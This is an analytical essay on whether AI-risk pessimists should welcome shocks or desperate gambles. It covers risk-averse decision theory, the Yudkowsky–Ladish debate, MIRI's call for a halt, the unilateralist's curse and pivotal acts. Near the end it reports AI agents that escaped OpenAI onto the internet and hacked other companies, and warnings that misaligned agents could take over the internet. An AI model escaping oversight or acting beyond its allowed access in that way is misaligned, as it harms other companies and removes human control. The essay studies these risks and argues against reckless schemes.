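Shocks also harm some people more than others. A financial crash takes some people's jobs and savings, and an accident kills some people and spares others. A pessimist who loses nothing in the crash and lives far from the accident leaves those losses to others, as the bank's owners do. The pessimist might even benefit, since people who predicted a disaster often gain influence after it happens.

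Sharing the loss does not prevent the mistake seen in the experiments. The participants chose between losses of their own, and people at a racecourse bet their own money. Having a stake in the outcome gives people a reason to judge a gamble carefully, but they can still misjudge it.

One partial check is to describe the same options in different ways. A 10% chance of survival is the same as a 90% chance of extinction, so a shock should look equally attractive under either description. If it appeals only when the pessimist thinks about extinction, the wording is influencing the choice. Passing this check would not make the shock a good idea, because the pessimist could still be wrong about its effects. Nor do the experiments show that any particular pessimist is too keen to gamble. People who are losing can also gamble too little, as the hockey coaches did when they waited until the last minute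 to pull their goalkeepers.

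## Risk aversion and futures worse than extinction

A risk-averse person prefers a safe option to a riskier one with the same average outcome. A more volatile transition is a gamble, but if AI can end only in survival or extinction, even the most risk-averse person should take that gamble when it makes survival more likely. Risk aversion becomes a separate reason to refuse if some possible futures are worse than extinction.

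### A rule for cautious people

Imagine a choice between 2 units of well-being for certain and a coin toss that gives either 5 units or nothing. The toss gives 2.5 units on average, so someone who maximises expected utility takes it. Many people would prefer the certain 2, and the philosopher Lara Buchak (2020), in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, defends that preference as rational.

Buchak's theory is called *risk-weighted expected utility*. It ranks an option's outcomes from worst to best, starts with the value of the worst one, and then adds each improvement in turn. Each improvement counts by a function *r* of the chance of getting at least that much. In the notation of Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, slightly simplified, the value of an option is

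*u*₁ + *r*(*P*₂)(*u*₂ − *u*₁) + *r*(*P*₃)(*u*₃ − *u*₂) + …

Here *u*₁ is the value of the worst outcome, *u*₂ the value of the next worst, and *P*₂ the chance of an outcome at least as good as the next worst. The function *r* rises from 0 to 1 as the chance does. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. For a risk-averse person, *r*(*p*) is less than *p* for chances between 0 and 1, as with *r*(*p*) = *p*². The coin toss is then worth 0.5² × 5 = 1.25, less than the certain 2. Economists more often explain caution by supposing that each extra dollar or year of life is worth less than the one before, but in Buchak's theory all 5 units keep their full value and the chance of getting them receives less weight.

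The theory can explain a pattern of preferences that expected utility cannot. People tend to prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also tend to prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, so no set of values for the prizes makes both preferences maximise expected utility. A risk-averse *r* can account for both preferences, because it can give an extra 1% chance of nothing more weight when the alternative is a certain $1 million than when both options will probably pay nothing.

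When survival (scored as one) and extinction (scored as zero) are the only outcomes, the formula reduces to *r*(*p*), where *p* is the chance of survival. Since *r* always rises with *p*, everyone prefers the higher chance, however cautious they are. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², raising the chance from 10% to 20% raises the value from 0.01 to 0.04. The chance of survival alone determines which option is better, so attitudes to risk don't matter here, for much the same reason that variance didn't. In the coin toss, the cautious person could choose the certain 2, which lies between the best outcome and the worst, but here there is no outcome between survival and extinction.

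### When extinction is in the middle

A long, miserable future would change that. For example, humanity might survive for ages under a cruel dictatorship that nobody can remove. We can score this future as −1, extinction as 0 and a flourishing future as 1. The chances in the table are illustrations, not estimates.

| | Misery (−1) | Extinction (0) | Flourishing (1) | Expected utility | Risk-weighted value, *r*(*p*) = *p*² |
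|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5% | 85% | 10% | 0.05 | −0.0875 |
| Shock | 15% | 60% | 25% | 0.10 | −0.215 |

The shock makes extinction much less likely and doubles the expected utility, but it still scores lower than the baseline under the risk-averse rule. The score is −1 plus the square of the probability of avoiding misery plus the square of the probability of flourishing. This gives −1 + 0.95² + 0.10² = −1 + 0.9025 + 0.01 = −0.0875 for the baseline and −1 + 0.85² + 0.25² = −1 + 0.7225 + 0.0625 = −0.215 for the shock. The shock's better chance of flourishing adds about 0.05 to the score, while its worse chance of avoiding misery subtracts 0.18.

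A much less cautious person would also reject the shock. If *r*(*p*) is *p* raised to some power, any power above about 1.25 is enough. A person at that threshold would accept a certain 42 or 43 units in place of a coin toss for 100. According to Mogensen, Buchak thinks a reasonable person can be far more cautious than this, caring up to five times as much about the worse half of the outcomes as about the better half. Someone at that limit would settle for a certain 17. Someone with no risk aversion would also refuse the shock if misery were more than one and a half times as bad as flourishing is good.

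The argument for volatility depends on the baseline being close to the worst possible outcome, so that a pessimist has little to lose. That premise is false in this example. Extinction is very likely under the baseline, but the worst outcome is a future of misery, and the shock triples the chance of that.

The choice also depends on how the probability removed from extinction is split between flourishing and misery. The shock moves 25 percentage points out of extinction, 15 to flourishing and 10 to misery. Expected utility favours the shock if a little more than half of the 25 points go to flourishing, but the risk-averse rule requires about 20.5. A cautious pessimist with good evidence that a shock would reduce the risk of extinction still needs to know how likely survival would be to bring flourishing rather than misery.

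### Pettigrew's argument

Under the risk-averse rule, certain extinction scores zero, which is higher than both the baseline and the shock. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2024), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew found that a similar result follows from assumptions that many longtermists accept. Longtermists think the most urgent priorities are to make a long future more likely and better. Pettigrew imagines a donor who can fund a charity that prevents extinction, fund one that works for a painless end to humanity, or do nothing. The donor measures value in years of extremely happy human life.

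| Future | Chance if the donor does nothing | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 1 in 100,000 | 10¹⁹ |
| Long but mediocre, or shorter and happy | About 99% | 10¹¹ |
| Extinction within a century | 1 in 100 | 10⁴ |
| Long and miserable | 1 in 10 million | −10¹⁹ |

Either donation changes the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 and the chances of the other futures in proportion. By expected utility, preventing extinction is worth about a billion happy years of life, mainly because the long happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one.

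If the donor is moderately cautious, with *r*(*p*) = *p*^1.5, the 1-in-100,000 chance of the happy future counts as only about 1 in 32 million. The miserable future counts as about 1 in 6.7 million, which is more than its actual probability. It carries almost five times as much weight as the happy future, although it is far less likely. Preventing extinction makes both futures more likely, which is bad on balance by this rule, so the donor should pay for the painless end.

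So far the argument applies only to cautious donors. Pettigrew extends it to everyone with an example about a party during the Covid-19 pandemic. The organiser can spend the budget on air filters or better food, and would happily risk an infection for the food, but most guests would not. Pettigrew thinks the organiser should buy the filters, and concludes that people whose choices might harm others should adopt a blend of those others' attitudes to risk, giving extra weight to the most cautious. By this rule, even a bold donor should fund the painless end, since most people are fairly cautious.

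Pettigrew does not want anyone to do this. He thinks the conclusion must be wrong but can't find the mistake, and he offers the argument as a challenge to longtermists. Some changes to the model also reverse the result. If art, science and other achievements made the long happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable, the donor in the example would go back to preventing extinction. For a slightly more cautious donor (with a power of 1.6), they would have to make it about 8.5 times as valuable.

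For a pessimist who accepts this reasoning, a shock could be bad because it makes survival more likely. They would have to reject the argument for volatility even if all its claims about extinction were true.

### Whose caution counts

In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) doubt that decision-makers should adopt other people's attitudes to risk at all. They discuss Pettigrew's earlier example of a lead hiker who must decide in bad weather whether to climb on with several cautious companions roped behind. Most people would say the leader should turn back. An ordinary duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent explains this just as well as a duty to adopt their attitudes to risk. It also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a consenting patient without knowing how cautious the patient is, which Pettigrew's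 principle seems to forbid.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh add that some decisions affect who will exist, and therefore what attitudes to risk people will have. Suppose a couple can have a child now, who will grow up cautious and is equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy. Or they can wait and have a different child, who will grow up to love risk and is certain to be fairly satisfied. Whichever child they have, that child's attitude to risk implies that they should have made the other choice. Any shock large enough to redirect the next century would raise the same problem, since it would change who is born.

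Mogensen's objection concerns people who already exist. In *Utilitarianism and risk*, Pettigrew (2023) illustrates it with two people, Asa and Bea, whose well-being depends on whether a share index rises.

| | Index rises (50%) | Index does not rise (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe option | Asa 2, Bea 2 | Asa 2, Bea 2 |
| Gamble | Asa 5, Bea 0 | Asa 0, Bea 5 |

If both have the attitude *r*(*p*) = *p*², the gamble is worth 1.25 to each of them, so they both prefer the safe option. But the gamble produces 5 units in total whatever the index does, while the safe option produces 4. A utilitarian who adds up everyone's well-being before considering risk therefore sees no risk and picks the gamble.

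This violates *ex ante Pareto*, the principle that an option is better overall if it is better for each person, judged by their own prospects before anyone knows the outcome. Mogensen objects to this without assuming that the principle is true. He argues that Buchak and Pettigrew ask decision-makers to respect people's attitudes to risk, and that overruling everyone is a strange way to do that. In his example, two people both prefer the same one of two lotteries, but their combined well-being will be identical either way, so Pettigrew's method is indifferent between the lotteries.

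Pettigrew replies that a decision-maker owes the people affected a justification for the attitude to risk, but not for the choice that results from it. He grants that overruling a preference that everyone shares is surprising, but argues that Asa and Bea were each considering their own well-being while the decision-maker was considering the total, so they faced different decisions. Mogensen answers that when the totals are identical, any attitude to risk would permit either choice, so the decision-maker's defence does not depend on what these two people are like. That seems right, at least where overruling people does not increase the total.

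Mogensen thinks the problem can't be fixed for the distant future by working out how good each option is for each person, using that person's own attitude to risk, and then combining the results. Someone who exists in only some of the possible outcomes has no level of well-being in the others, so the first step can't be done for them. He concludes that respect for other people's attitudes to risk may have little to do with humanity's long-run future.

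Other people's attitudes to risk matter more when the shock would come in the next few years, because it would affect billions of people who are already alive. Many of them are cautious, and nobody has asked them whether they accept the risk. A pessimist who wants to cause a shock on their behalf cannot answer this objection by pointing out that future people have no settled attitudes to risk.

### What catastrophes do to survivors

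Even a person who wants above all to avoid a miserable future has no clear reason to want extinction. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that it would be better to turn miserable futures into good ones, for example by making permanent totalitarianism less likely. They also expect any realistic attempt to hasten extinction to involve weapons, environmental damage or reckless AI development. An attempt that failed to kill everyone could leave the survivors in the kind of miserable future that person wants to avoid.

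They also raise a doubt about the risk-averse rule. Suppose two planets have a 70% chance of both becoming utopias, worth 100 each, and a 30% chance of both becoming dystopias, worth −100 each. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², this gamble is worse than extinction. Humanity, on one of the planets, can end itself now, or it can wait and end itself later, with a 50% chance that a new technology will let it prevent civilisation on the other planet too. Waiting therefore offers a chance to stop a gamble that is worse than extinction under the rule. Yet ending now scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5, because the new middle outcome takes more weight from utopia than from dystopia. Anyone who uses this rule to argue against shocks should note that it can also penalise keeping options open.

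In *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013), Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, considered the survivors of catastrophes. Most catastrophes would leave survivors. In a 2008 survey that Tomasik cites, the median respondent gave engineered pandemics a 10% chance of killing more than a billion people in a single outbreak but only a 2% chance of causing extinction. For wars, the figures were 30% and 4%.

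Tomasik worries that a catastrophe would make war more likely, and that war would start a race to build powerful AI. War led the United States to build nuclear weapons during the Second World War, and Pakistan to build them after its defeat by India in 1971. Countries in such a race would take more risks and be less willing to compromise, including in ways that would protect powerless beings from suffering. Tomasik calls the worst catastrophes a "roll of the dice" on the conditions from which society develops. He expects a new roll to have more downside than upside, because he thinks today's world is unusually peaceful and humane by historical standards.

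If this is right, such a shock widens the spread of outcomes and lowers the average. But Tomasik's evidence is a handful of historical cases, and he also lists counterexamples. The Second World War led to the United Nations. In an experiment at a boys' camp in 1954, two hostile groups came together when they faced a problem that neither could solve alone. A slump might also slow technology and leave more time to think. Tomasik still guesses that harm usually leads to more harm, as when the First World War helped cause the Second.

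In 2015 he partly changed his mind. He now thought some catastrophes, such as an attack with an engineered pathogen, were more likely than he had believed to kill everyone rather than just cause chaos. For people who care only about reducing suffering, extinction would at least prevent future suffering, so he stopped supporting efforts to reduce extinction risks other than AI. He still said that nobody should ever support a catastrophe, because so many people care deeply about preventing one and there are better ways to work with them.

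Tomasik treats AI differently because an AI that killed everyone would probably settle space and might spread suffering there. The table above gives extinction a value of zero, which is right only if nothing good or bad follows it. If the AI that replaces humanity creates vast numbers of suffering minds, the future a pessimist expects without a shock may already be close to the worst possible. A shock that stopped this AI could then make the worst futures less likely. Fear of such futures is a reason to oppose shocks that make people more hostile to one another without stopping AI development, but not a reason to oppose every shock.

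Baumann (2019), in *Risk factors for s-risks*, offers a way to distinguish these shocks. An *s-risk* is a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far exceeding all suffering on Earth so far. Baumann names four factors that make s-risks more likely or more severe: very powerful technology, too little effort to prevent the suffering, weak security and law enforcement, and factions with sharply opposed values. He guesses that a world with all four would be more than four times as bad as a world with one, since a society can often make up for a single weakness. A war between major powers could worsen all four by speeding up weapons research, pushing safety aside, weakening the courts and deepening hatred. An accident that made rival governments cooperate might improve several of them.

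Another question is whether anyone may take this gamble for other people. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, compares two drivers who speed through a town and slightly endanger pedestrians. One is taking an injured person to hospital to prevent a lifetime of pain, while the other only wants to make somebody's pleasure more intense. Only the first driver seems justified, because the second exposes people to harm for what Knutsson calls a *pure benefit*, one that does not reduce anything bad. He concludes that measures against extinction should generally not increase the risk of severe suffering on a large scale.

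The shock in the table would fail this test. A pessimist can fairly reply that saving billions of living people from a violent death is like driving to the hospital, but most of the value of a long flourishing future belongs to people who do not exist yet, and on Knutsson's account creating happy lives is a pure benefit. He would rather prevent conflicts and help war victims in ways that make further conflict less likely, which could reduce the risk of the worst futures without gambling.

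## A 2022 dispute over how to act when survival looks unlikely

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and is among the most pessimistic writers on AI, argues that people who think extinction is almost certain should not favour desperate gambles. On 1 April 2022 he published a post announcing, supposedly on MIRI's behalf, a new strategy of "Death With Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem (how to avoid building misaligned AI), and asked how people who believed this ought to behave.

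Because of the date, some readers wondered whether Yudkowsky was joking. The safety researcher Jeffrey Ladish replied to the post in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022). He thought most of the post was serious, since he had heard Yudkowsky say the same things on other days. Yudkowsky had already used the phrase in September 2021, in a chat with invited guests published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021).

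### Counting in log odds

Yudkowsky measured "dignity" by the *log odds* of humanity's survival. The odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction, so a 1% chance of survival means odds of 1 to 99. If *p* is the chance of survival, dignity is log₂(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Doubling the odds therefore adds one unit of dignity, whatever the odds were before.

| Chance of survival | Chance after the odds double | Gain in percentage points |
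|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 |

The chance of survival, plotted against its log odds, forms an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Yudkowsky places humanity so far down the flat lower end that, in a line Ladish quotes, "doubling our chances of survival will only take them from 0% to 0%". Almost every useful project there looks worthless when measured in percentage points, which tempts anyone who wants a visible result to look for a scheme that would fix everything at once. Ordinary projects look worthwhile again when progress is counted in doublings of the odds. Going from 1% to 50% takes between six and seven doublings, though Yudkowsky does not expect enough of them to happen.

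Log odds and probability rank two options the same way if one calculates each option's overall chance of survival first and then converts it to log odds. The ranking can change if one instead averages the log odds of several possible futures. For example, someone with a 1% chance of survival might face a gamble that is equally likely to multiply the odds by eight or divide them by eight. The chance of survival would become either 7.5% or 0.13%, an average of 3.8%, so the gamble almost quadruples the overall chance but leaves the average log odds unchanged. One commenter on Ladish's post may have had this in mind when suggesting that Ladish's approach fits standard expected utility theory better than log odds do.

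This gamble also illustrates the argument for volatility. For someone who starts with a 90% chance of survival, it would lower the average chance to about 76%. For a pessimist who starts at 1%, it is a very good bet, as long as the eightfold gain is as likely as the eightfold loss. Yudkowsky's case against desperate schemes is, in effect, that real gambles are not so evenly balanced.

### Against desperate schemes

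Yudkowsky imagines someone with a clever plan for saving the world and good reasons to think it will fail. This person argues that if those reasons are right, everyone will die anyway, so it makes sense to act as if the plan will work.

Yudkowsky worries most that people who reason like this do not stop at one convenient assumption. They meet a second unwelcome fact, decide that it too would mean certain doom, and set it aside. If each assumption independently has a 10% chance of being true, someone who makes five of them is planning for a world that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the real one. He thinks expected utility could justify staking everything on an improbable assumption at most once, and that people who think this way usually lose track of how many they have made.

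Taking even one assumption for granted can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose a scheme gives humanity a 30% chance of survival if some assumption holds and no chance otherwise. Suppose also that the assumption has a 10% chance of holding, and that ordinary safety research gives a 4% chance of survival either way. A planner who takes the assumption for granted compares 30% with 4% and chooses the scheme, even though it gives only a 3% chance of survival overall (10% of 30%).

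Someone who hopes for a shock can make the same mistake. An accident might save humanity if it frightens governments, they respond with a treaty, every important country complies, and the treaty lasts until researchers solve alignment. Even if each step had a 50% chance given the ones before it, all four would happen only about 6% of the time. For someone who thinks humanity otherwise has a 1% chance of survival, that would still be an improvement, provided the accident did little harm the other 94% of the time.

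Yudkowsky expects more volatility to do harm, because he thinks surprises in a difficult technical field are more often bad than good. If an engineer has misunderstood something basic about rockets, the rocket is more likely to explode sooner than anyone predicted than to fly perfectly on half the fuel. A rocket works only if many things are right at once, so far more unplanned changes would ruin it than improve it. He expects alignment to be worse than rocketry, since developers cannot fully test a system before they have to rely on it. He therefore discounts optimistic estimates heavily. He treats a plan that seems to have a 40% chance of working as having no chance, and he would give only about 50% to a plan that seemed to him certain to work.

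If he is right, the third premise of the argument for volatility is false, because a shock lowers the average outcome as well as widening the spread. In the bell-curve model, though, a shock that doubles the spread still raises the pessimist's chance of success unless it also lowers the mean from −1.5 to −3 or lower. A drop half that size leaves the chance at 13%, about twice the baseline.

The size of the good surprises matters as well as their rarity. Suppose three surprises in four halve the odds of survival and the fourth multiplies them by eight. Someone who starts with a 1% chance would end up with an average chance of about 2.2%, because the chance can fall by at most one percentage point but can rise by much more. So the argument can hold even if surprises are mostly bad. To defeat it, Yudkowsky also needs the good surprises to be small, or people to waste them.

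He has a reason to expect waste. He doubts that frightened people become more reasonable or careful, even when a sharp shock looks like exactly what they need. In the 2021 discussion, a participant asked whether it was hopeless to make the public so afraid of AI research that every project became harder. Yudkowsky replied that the fear might buy three months or two years of delay, but that he saw no plan for using the time. It might also make it impossible to run a project that could exploit a technical breakthrough. He thought officials were likely to turn public alarm into an argument for building their own country's AGI first. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the mental work people can.)

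The participant pointed out that public hostility had probably slowed the genetic modification of humans by much more than three months. Yudkowsky answered that nobody had steered that hostility, and that it ruled out good uses along with bad ones and drove the science into other countries. Both could be right. The example shows that public fear can slow a technology for a long time, and that the people who want the delay may not get to choose its form. Yudkowsky's general claim about frightened people is a prediction, and the record of how institutions have responded to accidents is a better test of it than a single example.

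His last objection is that desperate schemes use up the people, money and trust needed to exploit a lucky break. In 2021 he said he saw no way out through hard work alone and could only prepare for a "miracle", meaning a favourable surprise that his picture of the world does not predict. Among other preparations, he wanted a team of trustworthy people who could run large machine-learning projects without publishing the results, since a world that got lucky would probably need such a team. He opposes lying to the public for a similar reason, because people who have deceived everyone about the danger cannot expect to be believed when they later have something useful to say.

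In the earlier example, preparation can determine whether the shock is worth having. If a team is ready to use the rare good surprise and it increases the odds eightfold, the average chance of survival rises from 1% to 2.2%. If nobody is ready and the surprise only doubles the odds, the average falls to about 0.9%.

### Playing to your outs

Ladish accepts nearly all of this but dislikes the name "dying with dignity." It makes him think of a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting, and he doubts that many people will work hard for a goal that sounds like giving up. His alternative, which he credits to a conversation with Eli Rose and Seraphina Nix, comes from *Magic: The Gathering*, a card game in which players draw from decks they have built.

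An *out* is a card that would let a losing player win. Suppose a player will lose next turn without one particular card, and two copies remain among the 40 cards in the deck, giving a 5% chance of drawing one. The player could limit the damage and lose more slowly. Playing to the outs instead means making whatever move will win if the card comes, even if it leads to a heavier defeat the other 95% of the time.

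This is threshold reasoning, like pulling the goalkeeper, but it is not a preference for volatility for its own sake. Reshuffling the deck would not make the next card more likely to be a winner. A card player gains by finding a specific way to win and being ready to take it, and most shocks to the world don't provide one.

Ladish says his strategy is the same as Yudkowsky's and only the mindset differs. He wants people to acknowledge that they will probably lose, and he tells them not to stake everything on one clever scheme. Nobody has a list of humanity's "outs", the ways it could still survive, so playing to them may mean spending most of one's time looking for some. He suggests searching for new approaches to alignment, recruiting exceptionally talented researchers, and finding policies that would gain time or slow the race between developers. He also rejects "crazy or violent" plans,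 most of which he considers stupid and unlikely to work.

Any successful plan will probably need several things to go right, and Yudkowsky thinks it is legitimate to work on one of them even if the others look unlikely. This differs from the stacking of convenient assumptions that he warns against, although the probabilities multiply in the same way. If humanity cannot survive without secure laboratories, for example, then work on security is useful in every future in which humanity survives. But humanity might survive even if a convenient assumption is false, and a plan built on that assumption could make such survival less likely.

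### Unknown outs and easy damage

Several commenters thought that Ladish's metaphor would encourage the recklessness he rejects. Joe Collman objected that people trying to survive AI, unlike *Magic* players, do not know their outs. What looks like an out may not be one, and a person may think of only a small share of the outs that exist. A drastic plan to delay AI can look rational to someone who assumes, perhaps without noticing, that nobody else has a better idea, and the plan may ruin other people's chances. Ladish replied that he did not know of any outs himself, but that people without any route to victory would probably lose.

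Another commenter named an out that pessimists easily overlook, the possibility that the next few turns will be less devastating than they look. A player who could win that way will usually do better to play normally than to sacrifice everything for a particular card. Similarly, part of humanity's chance of surviving AI comes from the possibility that the pessimists are wrong, and a shock that would help only if they are right puts that part at risk. If a pessimist gives survival a 10% chance, mostly because alignment might turn out to be easier than expected, such a shock would put most of that 10% at risk.

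A third commenter worried that a hundred people who each play to their own outs, with no shared leadership, would do many unrelated things and often obstruct one another. The danger of many actors gambling separately is even greater when the actors are AI developers.

Collman also argued that it is much easier to devise a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem. If one dangerous plan can undo twenty good ones, a slogan has to inspire more than twenty good plans for every dangerous one to do more good than harm. He expected Ladish's post to help most of its readers, but he thought the harm from a few exceptions could outweigh that benefit. Ladish agreed that this was a real concern, but he took some comfort from the incompetence of people drawn to destructive plans, such as Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. That comfort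 is limited, since the cult killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands. The asymmetry also applies to unplanned shocks. If there are many more ways to damage governments and laboratories than to improve them, a random shock will usually leave them worse prepared.

The metaphor also leaves out the harm a player might do in order to win. In a card game any win is better than any loss, so a player should take the best out, however poor it is. One commenter noted that a drastic action might be worth a great deal of pain if it improved humanity's chances by 2%, but perhaps not if it improved them by 0.02%. A player who cares only about winning would take the action in both cases. The size of the improvement matters for shocks because an accident or a crash would certainly hurt people, but might barely improve humanity's chances of survival.

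Another commenter listed possible outs. In the first, someone deploys a fairly strong AI system in a dangerous and very damaging way shortly before AGI arrives, and the shock gives the world a slim chance to rein in research. The commenter did not suggest causing such an accident. This scenario is probably the closest anyone in the exchange came to the argument for volatility. It is more specific than a wish for turbulence, since the commenter specified the kind of accident, when it would happen and the response that would have to follow.

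### MIRI turns to a halt

In 2021, Yudkowsky did not think politics could save humanity. In the discussion that September, he said that even a handful of major governments could not stop somebody from building a lethal AGI within months or a couple of years of the first one, unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it. He had written fiction about a world that shut down progress in computing, but he said "Earth was never going to go down that route".

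By 2024 MIRI was pursuing something like that route. In its *April 2024 Newsletter*, MIRI said it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about an agreement between governments to stop the most advanced AI development for a very long time. Its new top priority was public communication and policy. In its communications strategy that year, MIRI aimed to convince the major powers to shut down such development worldwide, and said that nothing less would prevent disaster.

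This change supports Collman's warning about unknown outs. MIRI now considers an international halt the most viable path, although its co-founder had dismissed anything of the kind three years earlier. A pessimist who had carried out a drastic scheme in 2022, believing nothing else could work, might have destroyed the credibility with governments that MIRI's present plan requires. Governments have not agreed to a halt, however, which makes the example weaker.

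In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI's researchers find an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in every scenario they consider except a halt, in which countries build the ability to stop dangerous AI work and then use it. One of the scenarios they reject is a volatile and perhaps slower transition, in which countries slow each other's AI projects through sabotage and deterrence. They also reject a lightly regulated world like today's, so their findings do not settle which of the two is worse.

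Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) went on to draft the treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would halt dangerous advances in AI while letting people keep using current, safe applications. Scher and colleagues think its measures would be technically sufficient today, but that the political will for them does not yet exist.

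MIRI has mostly tried to create that will by persuasion. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list, according to MIRI (2025). MIRI also collects statements by Chinese officials to show that China is willing to discuss global rules for AI. In November 2026 it launched an advertising campaign against superintelligence. A sympathetic critic, rcc (2026), complained in *rcc's Shortform* that the advertisement appeals to people's fear of extinction without explaining why superintelligence would cause it. Yudkowsky himself had doubted in 2021 that anyone could direct public fear towards a chosen end.

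Events may have helped persuade people. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes a summer in which AI agents got out of OpenAI onto the internet and hacked other companies. MIRI now says that the global conversation on AI has begun, and it mentions these incidents alongside a resignation from Anthropic and calls from company heads and more than a thousand employees for a slowdown. MIRI had a draft treaty ready when these events happened.

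## AI developers who each take a long shot

One of Ladish's commenters worried that a hundred people each taking their own long shot would get in one another's way. The problem could be worse with AI companies, because if one of them loses control of a powerful enough system, the others' successes may no longer matter.

In an example from an online forum, an AI developer has a desperate plan with a 10% chance of making the world safe and a 90% chance that the developer loses control of its AI. If humanity would otherwise have a 5% chance of survival, the plan doubles that chance, so a pessimist should favour it.

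### Three gamblers instead of one

Now suppose three developers each have a plan with those odds. The table shows four ways in which their attempts could be connected.

| How the attempts are connected | Calculation | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| All three try at once, independently, and any failure is fatal | 0.1³ | 0.1% |
| All three use the same method, so they succeed or fail together | 0.1 | 10% |
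| They try in turn, and the first result settles everything | 0.1 | 10% |
| Failures are harmless, and one success is enough | 1 − 0.9³ | 27.1% |

Suppose humanity has a 5% chance of survival, and one developer can double it by taking a gamble that has a 10% chance of working. If three developers each take such a gamble, the attempts are independent, and any failure is fatal, the chance of survival falls to 0.1%, a fiftieth of what it was with no gambles. Each gamble would need about a 46% chance of working for the three together to match a single 10% gamble.

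Adding more developers who each take a long shot also reduces the variance. With only two outcomes, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of survival. It falls from 0.0475 when *p* is 5% to 0.001 when *p* is 0.1%, because almost every possible future is then the same disaster.

Failures have done little harm so far. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents hacked at least two other companies in July 2026, an incident described in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, if equally misaligned, could take over the entire internet. If he is right, developers may be approaching a point where any failure could be fatal.

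Amodei adds that similar but milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, which suggests that the companies share some weaknesses. Shared weaknesses are bad when failures are harmless, because three copies of one method have only a 10% chance of at least one success, compared with 27.1% for three independent methods. But when any failure is fatal, three copies are much safer than three independent methods.

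### The unilateralist's curse

Unlike the developers in the table, real developers have to estimate their odds. The one with the most optimistic estimate is the most likely to go ahead. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) gives the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 for hunting. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

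In their model, several people could each take an action that affects everyone. All want what is best for everyone, but each estimates the action's value with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If the action is harmful, and each person has a chance *p* of wrongly judging it worthwhile, the chance that at least one of *n* people acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With five people and a 20% chance of error, that is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

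Nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards action. However, the 67% depends on the errors being independent. If all five relied on the same faulty argument and erred together, the chance would be only 20%.

People in this position can correct for the curse by asking what it would mean if they were the only one in favour of acting. In one version of the model, someone who is the only person able to act should do so if they estimate that acting has any positive value, but if four people could act, each should do so only if their estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. They could also leave the decision to a vote, to the law or to one member chosen by an arbitrary rule, such as the tallest, since that person is no more likely to be wrong than anyone else.

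*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support such conformity. Having many independent judges also helps when an action is good, since one of them will probably take it even if others are too cautious. The case for deferring to others is therefore strongest when a mistake would be irreversible, as it would be with an AI that nobody can control.

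The curse also applies to pessimists who are thinking of causing a shock. If a hundred of them consider the same harmful act of sabotage, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly deciding that it would help, there is a 63% chance that at least one goes ahead.

### Pivotal acts

If many separate gambles are so dangerous, one developer could respond with a *pivotal act*, a single large action that moves humanity onto a safer path, usually by stopping everyone else from building dangerous AI. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022) quotes Yudkowsky's example of using an AI to burn all GPUs, the chips that developers train AI systems on. Yudkowsky argues that no AI weak enough to be safe could reliably stop the other developers.

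Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, agrees that AGI could cause extinction and that some project will probably build an unsafe version if the world lets them all continue. But in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) he argues that planning a pivotal act does harm years before anyone could carry it out. A company with such a plan must hire people who are willing to attack other companies. Outsiders become reluctant to work with it, and its staff trust one another less as it grows. If it gets the power to act, it will feel pressure to use that power before rivals can respond. Rivals hear about the plan from former employees, and because they fear for their property and perhaps their safety, they race to build AGI first.

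The company hopes the first result will settle everything, but it could frighten its rivals and cause several rushed attempts at once.

Critch also thinks the reasoning overlooks help from outsiders. A company that has built something alarming could show it to influential people outside the company who had not believed it was possible, and they could help regulate it. He wants humanity to be able to shut down hardware in an emergency, but does not want AI developers to be the ones planning to do it.

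Several commenters replied that people who favour pivotal acts have already considered persuasion and expect it to fail. One said that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. Critch answered by proposing a *pivotal process*, in which many governments and companies each contribute part of the change. His example was a worldwide network of devices that could disable any hardware running rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked who would control the network and what would happen to countries that refused to join. Yudkowsky also wrote that he had talked about burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening such measures are.

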